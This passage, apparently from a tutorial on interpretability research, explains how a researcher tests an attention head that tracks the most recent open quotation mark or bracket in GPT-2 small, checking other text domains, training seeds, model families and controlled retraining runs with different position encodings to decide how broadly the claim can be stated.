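The result holds on novels too. On Python code, the head also attends to the most recent opening bracket that is still open. "Tracks open quotations" was therefore too narrow, so the claim becomes "This head attends to the most recent quotation mark or bracket that is still open." If the effect had appeared only in news, the claim would have to be limited to news text.

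**Other seeds.** The researcher searches every layer of Stanford's five copies of GPT-2 small for a head that behaves this way. Four of the five have one, so the claim becomes "GPT-2 small usually develops a head that attends to the most recent open mark," without naming a particular head. If no copy had one, the claim would cover only OpenAI's released model, and it would be unclear whether the seed was responsible, because the Stanford copies were also trained on different text.

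GPT-J and Phi-2 would be poor choices for testing unrelated families because they share GPT-2's vocabulary. The researcher instead tests Pythia and Llama 2, which use rotary encoding, and Galactica, which has a learned position table. Of these three, only Galactica has such a head. The researcher revises the claim to "We found this head in two families with learned position tables and in neither of two families with rotary encoding." This pattern across four families does not yet identify a cause.

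The researcher trains GPT-2 small from scratch three times with the learned position table and three times with rotary encoding, using the same three seeds, text, tokenizer, optimizer and number of steps for both. If the head forms in all three runs with the table and in none of the others, and the losses are similar, the researcher can write "In GPT-2 small's recipe, this head forms with a learned position table but not with rotary encoding." If the head forms in both sets of runs, the position table is not the explanation, and the researcher has to test another difference between the families. If the rotary models have a much higher loss, they might lack the head because they learned less, and the claim should stay as it was after the comparison of families.
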